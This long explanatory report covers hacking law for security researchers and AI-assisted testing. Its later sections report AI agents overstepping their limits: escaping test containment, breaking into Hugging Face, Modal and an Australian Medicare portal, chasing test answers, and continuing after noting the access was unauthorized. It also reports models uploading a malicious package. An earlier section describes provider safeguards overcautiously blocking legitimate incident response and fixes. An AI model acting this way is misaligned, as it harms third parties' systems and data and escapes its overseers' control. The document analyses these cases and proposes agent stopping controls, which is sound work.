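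David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China had already done so. He had no direct evidence, but his reasoning shows why a company can't relax when intruders turn out to be harmless. Anyone else could have used the same route, and a capable intelligence service would not have told a reporter.

### Why AI providers face the same problem

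When someone asks an AI model to write an exploit, the model's provider has less evidence of intent than the owner of a hacked system. The owner can eventually check the logs to see whether the intruder copied anything. The provider sees mostly the request, and an engineer checking a repair can send the same request as a criminal planning a theft. The exploit may then run on a machine the provider can't see. Criminals have also posed as authorised testers to get this kind of help, so a provider can't rely on the explanation given with a request.

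Anthropic and OpenAI now verify security professionals and give those they approve models that refuse less often. Antipov (2026) describes both programmes in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, based partly on TechCrunch reporting. OpenAI's, called Trusted Access for Cyber, covers finding flaws, analysing malicious programs and checking repairs. Riskier work, such as developing exploits, requires further levels of approval. The level depends on the person's identity, employer and type of work, and on how well they protect their account. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program works similarly and still blocks clearly malicious work such as ransomware and mass data theft.

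Verification relies on a real name, which is risky for a criminal to give because it leaves a record that police can follow. Verification can't show what an approved person will do later, and someone could steal an approved account, which is presumably why OpenAI considers account security.

Legitimate users say the checks often get in their way. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, pointed out that it is hard to confirm a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, since the faulty code may be impossible to reach in practice. Others in Antipov's report complained that the same request could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, even after verification. In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), techtipsy, a product engineer, writes that Claude found a security problem in their own product that needed only a one-line fix, but the safeguards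 then stopped Claude. Applying for an exemption would have meant submitting an identity document, waiting several working days and giving up special limits on how long Anthropic keeps their data.

During the July intrusion into its systems, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its staff first tried commercial models, which blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company wrote that the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It used GLM-5.2 instead, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. The Record reported that OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Cisco's security research group, Talos, calls the time defenders lose this way a "safety penalty" and notes that attackers don't face it.

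These accounts come from people who would benefit from looser rules, and none includes a rate of wrongful refusals. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the filters hardly affect them because they use AI only for preparatory work, such as explaining unfamiliar code. Providers also have reasons to be strict. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, partly because of a report that people could bypass their safeguards, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*.

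Still, a check is useful only if it hinders criminals more than it hinders honest users, and some current requirements may do the opposite. A wait of several days harms a company under attack but doesn't affect a criminal who downloads an open model and never applies. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open models. Hugging Face made that switch, although it also liked keeping the stolen credentials on its own machines.

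Providers could ask for better evidence in at least some cases. A developer who wants help securing their own website could prove that they control it by posting a random code from the provider on the site, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require identity documents. An intruder who had already taken over the site could do the same, so the provider would still need to refuse plainly harmful requests. The method also wouldn't help a researcher who tests other companies' products. The nearest equivalent for them is written permission from the vendor, which the provider could confirm with the vendor directly.

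## What the law makes of intent

Criminal law separates intent from motive. Intent is meaning to do an act, such as entering a system, and motive is the reason for doing it. When a bug showed ChatGPT users parts of strangers' chat histories in March 2023, those users did not intend to see them. Hacktron's researchers did intend to enter OpenAI employees' accounts, and their motive was to show OpenAI how serious the flaw was.

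Under most laws against unauthorised access, guilt depends on intent but not on motive. A neighbour who climbs through an open window to prove that a house is easy to burgle has still entered on purpose and without permission. A prosecutor may drop the case or a judge may pass a lighter sentence because the motive was good, but if entering that way is an offence, the neighbour has committed it.

There are sensible reasons for a law to ignore motive. Anyone caught can claim a good one, and the claim is hard to disprove. The owner of a system also has a right to decide who tests it, and someone whose private conversation is read loses the same privacy whatever the reader intended. But such a law treats a person who reports a flaw the same as one who sells the data, which may discourage people the owner would want to hear from. Some countries leave prosecutors to decide which cases to bring,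 while others have written down what a researcher must do to avoid punishment.

### The elements of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

To convict someone of the basic offence under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must prove that the person intentionally accessed a computer, did so without authorisation or beyond it, and thereby obtained information. The Act applies only to "protected" computers, but these include every AI platform, since the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) notes that the term covers at least every computer connected to the internet.

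The word "intentionally" excludes accidents. Someone who follows a link and lands in a stranger's conversation has not committed the offence. If they realise what they are looking at and open a second conversation, they have accessed that one intentionally.

An outsider who breaks into a server commits the same offence, with the same penalties, as a customer who signs in properly and then opens another customer's conversations. Both act without authorisation, because the outsider has no permission to use the system and the customer has gone beyond the part they are permitted to use.

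The Senate committee that reported on the 1986 Act explained that merely observing data counts as obtaining information, so a researcher who reads a conversation on screen has obtained it even without saving anything. A list of table names probably counts too. Vendors' rules against copying protect users and help a researcher show good faith, but obeying them doesn't prevent a prosecutor from proving that the researcher obtained information.

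A first offence of this basic kind carries up to a year in prison. Under the Act, certain aims raise the penalty or make the conduct a different offence.

| What prosecutors must also prove | Maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|
| The person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain | Five years |
| The person acted to further another crime or a civil wrong | Five years |
| The person intended to defraud, and obtained something of value by it | Five years |
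| The person intended to extort money or something else of value, and made a threat or demand | Five years |
| The person intended to cause damage, and caused certain serious kinds of harm | Ten years |

The maximum for the basic offence also rises to five years if the information is worth more than $5,000, whatever the person wanted it for. Source code or a large database of conversations could easily be worth that much.

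A prosecutor could argue that a researcher who broke in to earn a bounty acted for "private financial gain". This argument is weak if the vendor offered the bounty in advance and the researcher followed its rules, because the vendor had arguably authorised the access. It is stronger against someone who breaks into a company that offers no bounty and then asks for payment.

A researcher who threatens to publish customers' data unless the company pays commits extortion. Giving the vendor 90 days before publishing the flaw is normally not extortion, because the researcher is asking for a repair, not money. A worried company can mistake one for the other, so researchers are wise to leave any mention of payment out of a message that sets a deadline.

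The Act also punishes people who enter without authorisation and recklessly cause damage, which includes making a service unavailable. A tester who has broken in and keeps repeating an exploit that crashes the service could be reckless even without wanting to harm anyone.

### Authorisation after Van Buren

Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant in Georgia who looked up a licence plate in a law enforcement database for about $5,000. The request was part of an FBI operation. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he received 18 months in prison.

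The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in June 2021 by six votes to three. It held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. The Act does not cover those who have "improper motives for obtaining information that is otherwise available to them". The Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. Van Buren was authorised to access the information, so his corrupt reason for obtaining it made no difference.

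The Court relied partly on the law's history. The 1984 version referred to the "purposes" for which a person used their access, and Congress removed the word in 1986. The Court also pointed out that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to check the news on a work computer. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that whether people are entitled to information depends on the circumstances, as with other kinds of property.

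The decision helped a man with a bad motive because his purpose could not turn permitted access into unauthorized access. By the same logic, a researcher who gets past a login screen to help the owner has still entered without authorization, just as a thief would have.

In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too. Suppose someone uses their own account to test whether a chatbot will produce hate speech, although the company's usage policy forbids such tests. This is no offence if only technical barriers count, because the account is theirs to use, but it might be one if contracts count as well. Courts have tended to read the Act narrowly in recent years, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) observes, and that favours the tester.

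A server with no barrier is a harder case. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a person violates the Act by bypassing rules such as username and password requirements, but it treated information open to the public differently. DeepSeek's database had no password when Wiz found it, so Wiz could argue that there was no barrier to bypass. However, LinkedIn meant its public profiles to be seen, while DeepSeek presumably left its chat logs open by mistake. The researchers who guessed a password to enter McHire would have found it much harder to rely on *hiQ*.

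A flaw in a platform's access controls doesn't amount to permission to bypass them. On most AI platforms, a login system is supposed to keep users apart, and the vulnerability is that it fails to. The US Justice Department observes in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of its manual for prosecutors that in real violations "the technology all too often 'permits' the defendant's illegal access". Prosecutors are concerned with whether the person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and a login screen is good evidence that they did.

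### Why a company cannot authorise an intrusion afterwards

A vendor pleased with a report may want to forgive how the researcher obtained it, but the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision in *United States v. Sullivan* limits the effect of that forgiveness. The amended opinion is reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

In October 2016, hackers got into a private account where Uber stored code, found keys to the company's cloud storage, and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, and some of his staff tracked down the hackers. Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a confidentiality agreement that described the intrusion as research under its bug bounty programme and did not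 mention that they had downloaded anything.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony, and he received three years' probation. The second charge required prosecutors to prove that the hackers had committed a felony. Sullivan argued that they had not, because Uber had authorised their access through the agreement. The court rejected this, holding that authorisation is "assessed at the moment of access", when the hackers had none.

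Dinzeo (2025), in *How a 'one-off' case could upend the CFAA*, reported a warning from the Security Innovation Network, a cybersecurity group, that the ruling could discourage companies and researchers from using bug bounties. The worry is understandable, because vendors sometimes need to forgive researchers who have strayed slightly outside the rules, and if the straying was an offence, the vendor's forgiveness doesn't undo it.

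But the judges argued in a footnote that Sullivan's view would be worse for researchers. If a company could grant permission retroactively, it could presumably withdraw it retroactively too, and a researcher who had followed the rules could later become a criminal. Hackers could also steal data and then demand retroactive permission as part of the ransom. This argument is convincing, because honest researchers need to know whether they have permission before they test, and the ruling protects permission they already have.

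It also matters that Sullivan hid the breach from a federal agency. A vendor that openly thanks a researcher, keeps accurate records and notifies whoever it must is in a very different position. It can still decline to sue or complain to the police, but it can't decide for the government that no offence took place.

The court did not decide whether a bug bounty can authorise access in advance, because nobody claimed that Uber's had. Microsoft's and OpenAI's terms say that research within the rules is authorised. A court would be unlikely to ignore that, but this appeals court has yet to rule on it. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's appeal, according to its *Order List* (2026), so the opinion stands. It binds federal courts in the western states, including California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

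For the same reason, OpenAI's later award to Hacktron could not authorise the intrusion. A court would look at the rules OpenAI had in force at the time and any permission Discourse had given for its own server.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for research. In May 2022 the Justice Department for the first time told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Prosecutors "should decline" a case if the available evidence shows that the person did, and intended to do, good-faith research.

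The department borrowed its definition from the head of the US Copyright Office, who had recommended it in 2021 for a different law. The definition has three parts:

- The person accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
- They carry out the work in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public.
- They use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer.

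Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner is not acting in good faith, even if they call it research. In announcing the policy, the Department of Justice added that claiming to do research is "not a free pass".

The policy therefore makes motive relevant again, but ties it to conduct. A researcher who wanted to help but copied a whole database would struggle to show that they had designed the work to avoid harm. Prosecutors probably don't read the word "solely" literally, because the department has long known that bug bounties pay researchers.

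Under the policy, the department will also not bring a case solely because someone broke the terms of service of a website open to the public, for example by creating fictional accounts on some kinds of website. This should reassure researchers who open a second account under an invented name, if the platform is open to anyone. But prosecutors may charge a person who is allowed to use only their own account on a shared service and "instead accesses someone else's account". They may also treat access as unauthorised from the moment a company clearly tells the person in writing to stop.

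The policy is still weaker than a legal defence. A defendant can put a defence to a judge and jury, who must acquit if it succeeds. The policy explicitly creates no enforceable rights, so a wrongly charged researcher can't use it to have the case thrown out. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that legal experts still advised caution for this reason. Prosecutors also decide whether to charge based on the available evidence, and the police may search the researcher's home and take their computers before there is enough to decide.

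The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made several further objections in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022). A future administration can rescind the policy at any time. The policy also has no effect on lawsuits by companies, for which the Act normally requires a loss of at least $5,000. The cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards that sum, so a company could reach it in a few days. The policy doesn't restrain state prosecutors either, some of whom have even broader anti-hacking laws.

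The Supreme Court was also sceptical of such assurances in *Van Buren*, where the government argued that its prosecutors had historically pursued only serious misconduct. The Court replied that the charging policy then in force, from 2014, stated only that some prosecutions "may not be warranted" and did not prohibit them. The 2022 policy is much firmer and makes a careless prosecution unlikely. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General before bringing charges against the specialists' advice.

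The policy still appears to be in force. The department has archived the 2022 press release, but there is no public sign that it has withdrawn the policy, which HackerOne was still building on in January 2026.

### The Dutch test and the Krol case

Dutch law makes it an offence to enter a computer system intentionally and unlawfully. As in the United States, the text of the law has no exception for researchers. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service has had a policy on ethical hacking since 2013, revised in 2020. Under this policy, prosecutors ask whether the person acted in an important public interest, whether they went further than necessary (proportionality), and whether they could have reached the same result by milder means (subsidiarity).

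The last two correspond closely to the words "minimum" and "necessary" in vendors' policies. Researchers can also use them to plan a test. The American definition requires a test designed to avoid harm, but doesn't directly address whether a milder test was available.

Dutch courts have used similar reasoning. In 2012 Henk Krol, a politician and journalist, received login details for patient records at the medical laboratory Diagnostiek voor U. He logged in, looked at several patients' files, printed some of them and took the story to the media. The District Court of Oost-Brabant accepted in February 2013 that exposing poor protection of medical records served a public interest. It still convicted him and imposed a €750 fine, because he had opened and printed more than he needed to make the point and had gone to the media without giving the laboratory enough time to respond.

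The small fine suggests that Krol's motive reduced his sentence, though it did not excuse the later files. The case also illustrates the difference between a policy and an argument that a court will consider. An American judge applying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no comparable step for considering whether the intrusion was proportionate.

Dutch prosecutors can be lenient when a researcher stops early. In December 2020 they decided not to prosecute Victor Gevers, a security researcher who said he had guessed the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account. They concluded that he had entered the account and had met the conditions for ethical hacking, although Twitter and the White House disputed that he got in. Many vendors would have treated guessing a password as a breach of their rules, so a researcher can lose a vendor's safe harbor even if prosecutors decline to charge them.

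### Belgium and Portugal put the limits in a statute

In February 2023, Belgium went further than the Netherlands by writing protection for researchers into law. A researcher who meets the conditions does not commit the hacking offence, even if the company never agreed to the test. Belgium revised the scheme in 2024 when it adopted NIS2, the EU directive on the security of important networks.

Portugal made a similar change through its own NIS2 law. The government published the decree in December 2025 and it took effect on 3 April 2026, according to Garrigues' *New legal framework for cybersecurity*. The decree added an article to the cybercrime law on acts that are not punishable because of the public interest in cybersecurity. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* notes that the article covers some testing done without explicit permission. Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates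 legislation to protect ethical security research* lists the main conditions, which the table compares with Belgium's.

| Condition | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No intent to defraud or cause harm | Solely to find flaws the researcher did not create, and to improve security by disclosing them |
| How far to go | Only what is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw | Only what is necessary to detect the flaw, without disrupting services or altering data |
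| Who must hear about it | The organisation and the national cybersecurity centre | The system's owner, those responsible for any personal data, and the national cybersecurity centre |
| When | A short notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 | Immediately |

Both countries assess motive through a list of conduct that can be checked, such as when the researcher sent the report and what the logs recorded them doing. A court can use this evidence even if it never learns what the researcher was thinking, and a thief would find this conduct hard to imitate.

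Portugal bars researchers from seeking money beyond their normal pay and from using aggressive or deceptive techniques, such as flooding a service with traffic. They may hold data temporarily but must delete it within ten days of the fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. Anthropic's rule bars keeping any data at all, so a researcher who follows Portuguese law may still break a vendor's policy.

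In Belgium, researchers may not publish a flaw without the national centre's consent. This protects users while the vendor fixes the flaw, but it removes the researcher's main way to pressure a slow vendor. If both the vendor and the centre are slow, the public may not hear about the flaw.

Strict conditions can also harm honest people who make a mistake. A researcher who tells the company straight away but has never heard of the national centre may have no protection, despite having done nearly everything right. A prosecutor with discretion could overlook that mistake. Still, a statute is better for anyone planning a test, because they can read the conditions beforehand and hold the state to them.

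Neither law applies outside its own country's courts. The largest AI platforms often have their servers in the United States, so a researcher in Lisbon who tests one might meet every condition in Portuguese law and still break American law.

### Reform in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they make a computer do something in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or longer if they intended to commit a further crime such as fraud.

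The knowledge requirement helps a researcher who honestly misread a vendor's scope and believed a system was included, but not one who knew they had no permission and thought the cause justified it. The Act, as passed, has no public interest defence.

Security companies have campaigned for a statutory defence for years, and the Home Office began a review of the Computer Misuse Act in 2021. In late 2025, the security minister Dan Jarvis announced that the government intended to amend the Act, and Infosecurity Magazine described a statutory defence for ethical hackers as the option under consideration. Such a defence could resemble Portugal's list of conditions, but the announcement does not protect anyone who tests a system before Parliament changes the law. Reform can be slow. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law to protect researchers in November 2024, and the coalition government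 collapsed the same month.

### What is specific to AI

Researchers who study how models behave have worried about copyright law as well as hacking law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks, including those that protect software. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years, and an exemption for good-faith security research has existed for about a decade.

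In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for a new exemption to study bias and other harmful outputs in generative AI. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office took the research seriously, but it concluded that the obstacles came mostly from companies' terms of service and their power to close accounts, neither of which an exemption from Section 1201 would have removed. It also doubted that much of the work, such as typing unusual prompts into a chatbot, involved bypassing a digital lock.

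The refusal is less damaging than it sounds, because researchers don't need an exemption to prompt a model if prompting isn't circumvention. But the Office's view doesn't bind a judge hearing a company's lawsuit, so researchers have some reassurance and no firm right. The decision also supports the argument by Longpre and colleagues that account suspensions need their own remedy.

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI in seven states and found that none creates an offence for researchers or contains a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses an AI model. The bills impose duties on large AI developers, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. Four of the bills had become law by August, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York.

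Any harm to researchers from a Michigan bill would be indirect. The bill requires developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without mentioning whether the system's owner consented. It covers disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, far more harm than any ordinary test would cause. Disclose.io worries that a developer will manage the risk by refusing anything that looks like hacking, including requests from people with permission.

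This is plausible, but disclose.io itself calls it an inference, and the project campaigns for safe harbors. Providers were refusing such requests before any legislature acted, so it would be hard to tell how much a new law had added. The more practical criticism is that legislators could have avoided the problem with a few words, as Connecticut did by defining a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system. That definition excludes a test the owner has approved.

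As a side effect, Connecticut's wording also seems to exclude an intruder who only reads or copies data, since that doesn't impair anything. This matters little for a law about catastrophes, and other laws still cover the theft. The definition also doesn't forbid a developer from refusing to help an authorised tester. There is a separate dispute over who is liable when an AI agent breaks in by itself, which Johnson (2026) describes as unsettled in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*.

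### One stranger's chat under three systems

Suppose a researcher with an ordinary account on an AI chat service changes a number in a web address and sees a stranger's conversation. They read a few lines to make sure it is real, close it, save nothing, report the flaw to the vendor within the hour and don't ask for money. The vendor's policy permits tests only on the researcher's own accounts.

In the United States, the researcher has probably committed the basic offence. They changed the number on purpose, they had permission to access only their own conversations, and reading someone else's counts as obtaining information. There was no fraud or extortion to aggravate the offence. A federal prosecutor would very likely decline the case under the 2022 policy, because the researcher reported the flaw quickly and made no copy. The main doubt is whether the researcher designed the test to avoid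 harm, since they could have opened a second account and tried to read a conversation of their own. The vendor could also sue if its investigation cost more than $5,000, although few companies would want the publicity.

Under Dutch law, the researcher has entered the stranger's conversation intentionally and probably unlawfully. Protecting thousands of private chats is a good public interest argument, and reading a few lines of one is far more restrained than printing several patients' files, as Krol did. The difficulty is again that the researcher could have used the second account to prove the same flaw less intrusively. A prosecutor would probably not bring charges, but if the case came to court, a judge could weigh all these factors before deciding on guilt.

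In Portugal, assuming Portuguese law covers the service, the outcome depends on whether the researcher met the conditions for exemption. The researcher looked only for a flaw, sought no money, changed nothing and kept no data, but a court might find that detecting the flaw didn't require reading a stranger's words. The researcher also told only the vendor. The exemption requires immediate notice to the national cybersecurity centre as well, so the researcher missed a condition and may have lost the exemption, despite behaving better than Krol in almost every respect.

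Opening 20 more conversations would badly weaken the researcher's legal position in all three countries. If the researcher had used two accounts of their own from the start, an American prosecutor would have little to charge, because the only private information obtained would have been the researcher's own. A Dutch prosecutor could hardly name a less intrusive test. In Portugal, the researcher would still be safest sending a copy of the report to the national centre.

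## When an AI agent carries out the test

The rules for testing assume that a person decides after each step whether to take the next one. An AI agent works with little or no human direction and can take hundreds of steps before anyone reads what it has found. In February 2026 the security firm CodeWall ran such an agent unattended against an AI platform at McKinsey. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, although nobody had told them to.

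### CodeWall's test of McKinsey's Lilli

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023 as an assistant for its more than 43,000 staff. They use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and ask questions about their work, sending it over 500,000 prompts a month. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall gave its agent a domain name, with no password or inside information. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent had read and write access to the platform's entire production database within two hours. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told the technology news site The Stack that gaining this access cost $20 in tokens.

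The agent found 22 entry points that required no login. One of them passed part of a visitor's request to the database as a command, one of the oldest kinds of web flaw. McKinsey's scanners had missed it, although Lilli had been running for more than two years. D'Angelo argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the way in was ordinary and that the AI mattered because of how much damage an intruder could do. Lilli's standing instructions were in the same database, so an intruder could have changed the advice every consultant received.

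CodeWall lists what was within the agent's reach:

| Type of data | Number |
|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| AI assistants | 384,000 |
| Passages from the research library | 3.68 million |
| Model settings, including standing instructions | 95 |

CodeWall emailed McKinsey a summary on 1 March. The next day McKinsey's head of information security asked for detailed evidence, and the firm closed the open entry points. CodeWall published its account on 9 March.

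### Whether the access was the minimum necessary

CodeWall says it limited its access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw, "determine the scope and impact", and document the evidence. This definition of "minimum" is broad, because a tester who wants to determine the full scope has a reason to measure everything.

The agent needed about 15 rounds of queries before live data came back. When the first real employee identifier appeared, it wrote "WOW!" in its reasoning log. That identifier proved the flaw, since an outsider without a login had obtained live data about a real person. CISA's model policy requires testers to stop at personal information, so a test under that policy would have ended there. Instead, the agent measured the whole store and combined the first flaw with a second one to read individual employees' search histories.

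McKinsey could have counted its own messages, so counting them during the test needed another justification. A large number conveys urgency, and McKinsey responded within a day, but a report that strangers could open the firm's stored chats would probably have alarmed its head of security just as much.

The search histories are harder to justify, since a consultant's searches can reveal which client is planning a takeover. McKinsey needed to know about the second flaw, and CodeWall presumably couldn't open two accounts of its own on an internal tool to demonstrate it. But CodeWall could have described the suspected flaw and let McKinsey try it between two staff test accounts. One history would have been enough in any case, and CodeWall mentions several.

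Changing any of Lilli's instructions would have been much worse, and CodeWall doesn't report doing so. It also doesn't explain how it established that the agent could change them.

It is unclear how much data the agent read. The commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* points out that CodeWall's post doesn't clearly distinguish between data the agent could have reached, data it opened and data it copied. The figures might be records retrieved or only row counts. D'Angelo notes that outsiders can't confirm every count or step, because CodeWall published no payloads (the exact inputs its agent sent). Withholding the payloads is defensible, but CodeWall could have said, without helping an attacker, which records it counted, which it read and which it copied.

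McKinsey told The Stack that an investigation supported by outside forensic specialists found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or clients' confidential information. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) paraphrases this as no evidence of access "beyond the researcher's test", but McKinsey's statement covers the researcher too.

CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts can both be true. McKinsey's statement is about clients and doesn't mention employees' identifiers or search histories. Consultants' chats are full of client information, so if the forensic finding is right, the agent probably counted the messages without reading many of them. The test would then have been considerably less intrusive than it appears from the headline figures.

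Both companies also stood to gain from their versions of events. CodeWall's post ends by inviting organisations to become early users of its testing service, and reporting 46.5 million messages promotes that service better than reporting one employee identifier would. McKinsey needed to reassure its clients. Also, a forensic team can find only what the logs recorded.

### What McKinsey's policy allowed

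Price told The Stack that CodeWall had followed McKinsey's disclosure policy, which in the company's view "counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". McKinsey publishes the policy through HackerOne, whose standard safe harbor lets each programme set the scope by listing systems. According to *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, neither CodeWall nor independent reporting has confirmed that Lilli's production systems were on McKinsey's list. The policy could have authorised the agent's actions on those systems only if they were listed, and even then CodeWall would have to show that it allowed the agent to continue after the first record.

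CodeWall also asked McKinsey for safe harbor when it reported the flaw. This was sensible, but a company can't authorise an intrusion afterwards, at least in the American courts bound by the *Sullivan* ruling. McKinsey later cooperated, including by correcting CodeWall's post before publication, but for the same reason this doesn't settle whether the test was authorised.

The agent had suggested McKinsey as a target. Price had asked a model to find well-known organisations with public disclosure policies, and it cited McKinsey's policy and recent updates to Lilli. Looking for a policy first is useful because it excludes companies that have never invited anyone to test, but finding one doesn't establish which systems it covers. Someone at CodeWall needed to read the policy's scope and compare it with the agent's plan before the test began.

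### A stopping rule for an agent

A human tester who sees a stranger's name on the screen can pause to think, but an agent may send its next query within a second, so its operator has to decide beforehand what will stop it. A workable rule needs at least the six controls in the table.

| Control | What it does | What CodeWall reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target list | Blocks every system that a person has not approved | A starting domain, but no list of permitted systems |
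| Query limits | Cap the number of requests and of records returned | None |
| Masking | Hides personal data before the model reads it | None |
| Halt at the first sensitive record | Stops the run until a person restarts it | The agent continued |
| Human approval | Makes each wider step wait for a person | No human in the loop |
| Complete logs | Record every request and what kind of data came back | 27 documented findings and some of the agent's reasoning, but no mention of a full log |

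CodeWall may have had controls that it didn't describe, but it is explicit about the lack of human involvement and presents this as a strength of its product.

The operator has to enforce these limits in software between the agent and the target, because a model may not follow limits that exist only in its instructions. During the intrusion into Hugging Face in July, one OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized", and the intrusion continued.

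The target list should cover both the platform and the services connected to it. CodeWall reports that its agent found 1.1 million files and 217,000 agent messages flowing through outside AI services. CodeWall doesn't say whether the agent contacted those services or only read McKinsey's records of them. A fixed list would have prevented the agent from contacting the services without approval.

Limits on query size matter because no filter detects all personal data. If a filter detects 90% of personal records and each query returns one, the agent will receive about 1.1 records on average (1/0.9) before the filter stops it. If each query returns 1,000 records, the agent's software already has all 1,000 before the filter can act, so smaller queries protect people more than a slightly better filter would. The average of 1.1 holds only if the filter's misses are random. A filter that didn't recognise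 McKinsey's employee identifiers would miss all of them, so the whole run also needs a cap, such as 20 records, whatever they contain.

Records should be masked before any text reaches the model. Many agents use a model on an AI company's servers, so a record the agent reads goes to that company even if the tester never saves a file. Software can replace each value with a label such as "name" or "email address", so the agent can still identify the kind of data it has found. The original record still reaches the tester's machine, so masking doesn't remove the need to halt.

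Human approval is most useful before the agent reaches a new system or more people's data. If the agent asked for approval at every step, the reviewer would soon start approving requests out of habit. In CodeWall's test, a person could have reviewed the count, the second flaw and the model settings separately. At ten minutes each, these reviews would have added half an hour, a short delay given that the flaw might have been there for two years.

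A supervised test underestimates how quickly a real attack would spread, because criminals' agents won't wait for approval. A company that wants to know how far an unattended agent could get can commission an unsupervised test, preferably on a copy of the platform filled with invented data.

Complete logs would have resolved much of the uncertainty about Lilli, because McKinsey could have compared them with its own. Such logs shouldn't include the full responses, because that would create another copy of the data. The time, query, number of records and field names are usually enough.

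### Intrusions nobody ordered

The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software. They had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Containment failed because the agents found ways to reach the internet through shared software that OpenAI had left connected to it, and they searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the events as a warning that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

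The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system and some private data. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, The Record reported. OpenAI's models also broke into accounts on other services, and the cloud company Modal Labs confirmed that an agent had accessed its systems, according to Fortune (2026).

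None of this improved the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answers but continued because they had read that the test also checked how an answer was found. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

Anthropic disclosed four intrusions between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company said it had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) recounts similar incidents at Google and Meta.

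While researching medical spending, an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 19 June, local time, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

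A careful human tester might also have used a small test file to demonstrate this flaw, but would then have reported it. When the agent finished, no one had told the government that its server was vulnerable or that someone had been inside it.

### How long the owners waited

OpenAI linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. By the next day, it had notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement. Hugging Face had by then detected the intruder and closed the flaws.

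On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published a notice about the risks shown by the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI agent had been inside the Medicare portal five weeks earlier, but nobody told the Australian government until September.

OpenAI had documented the Medicare incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier agent runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

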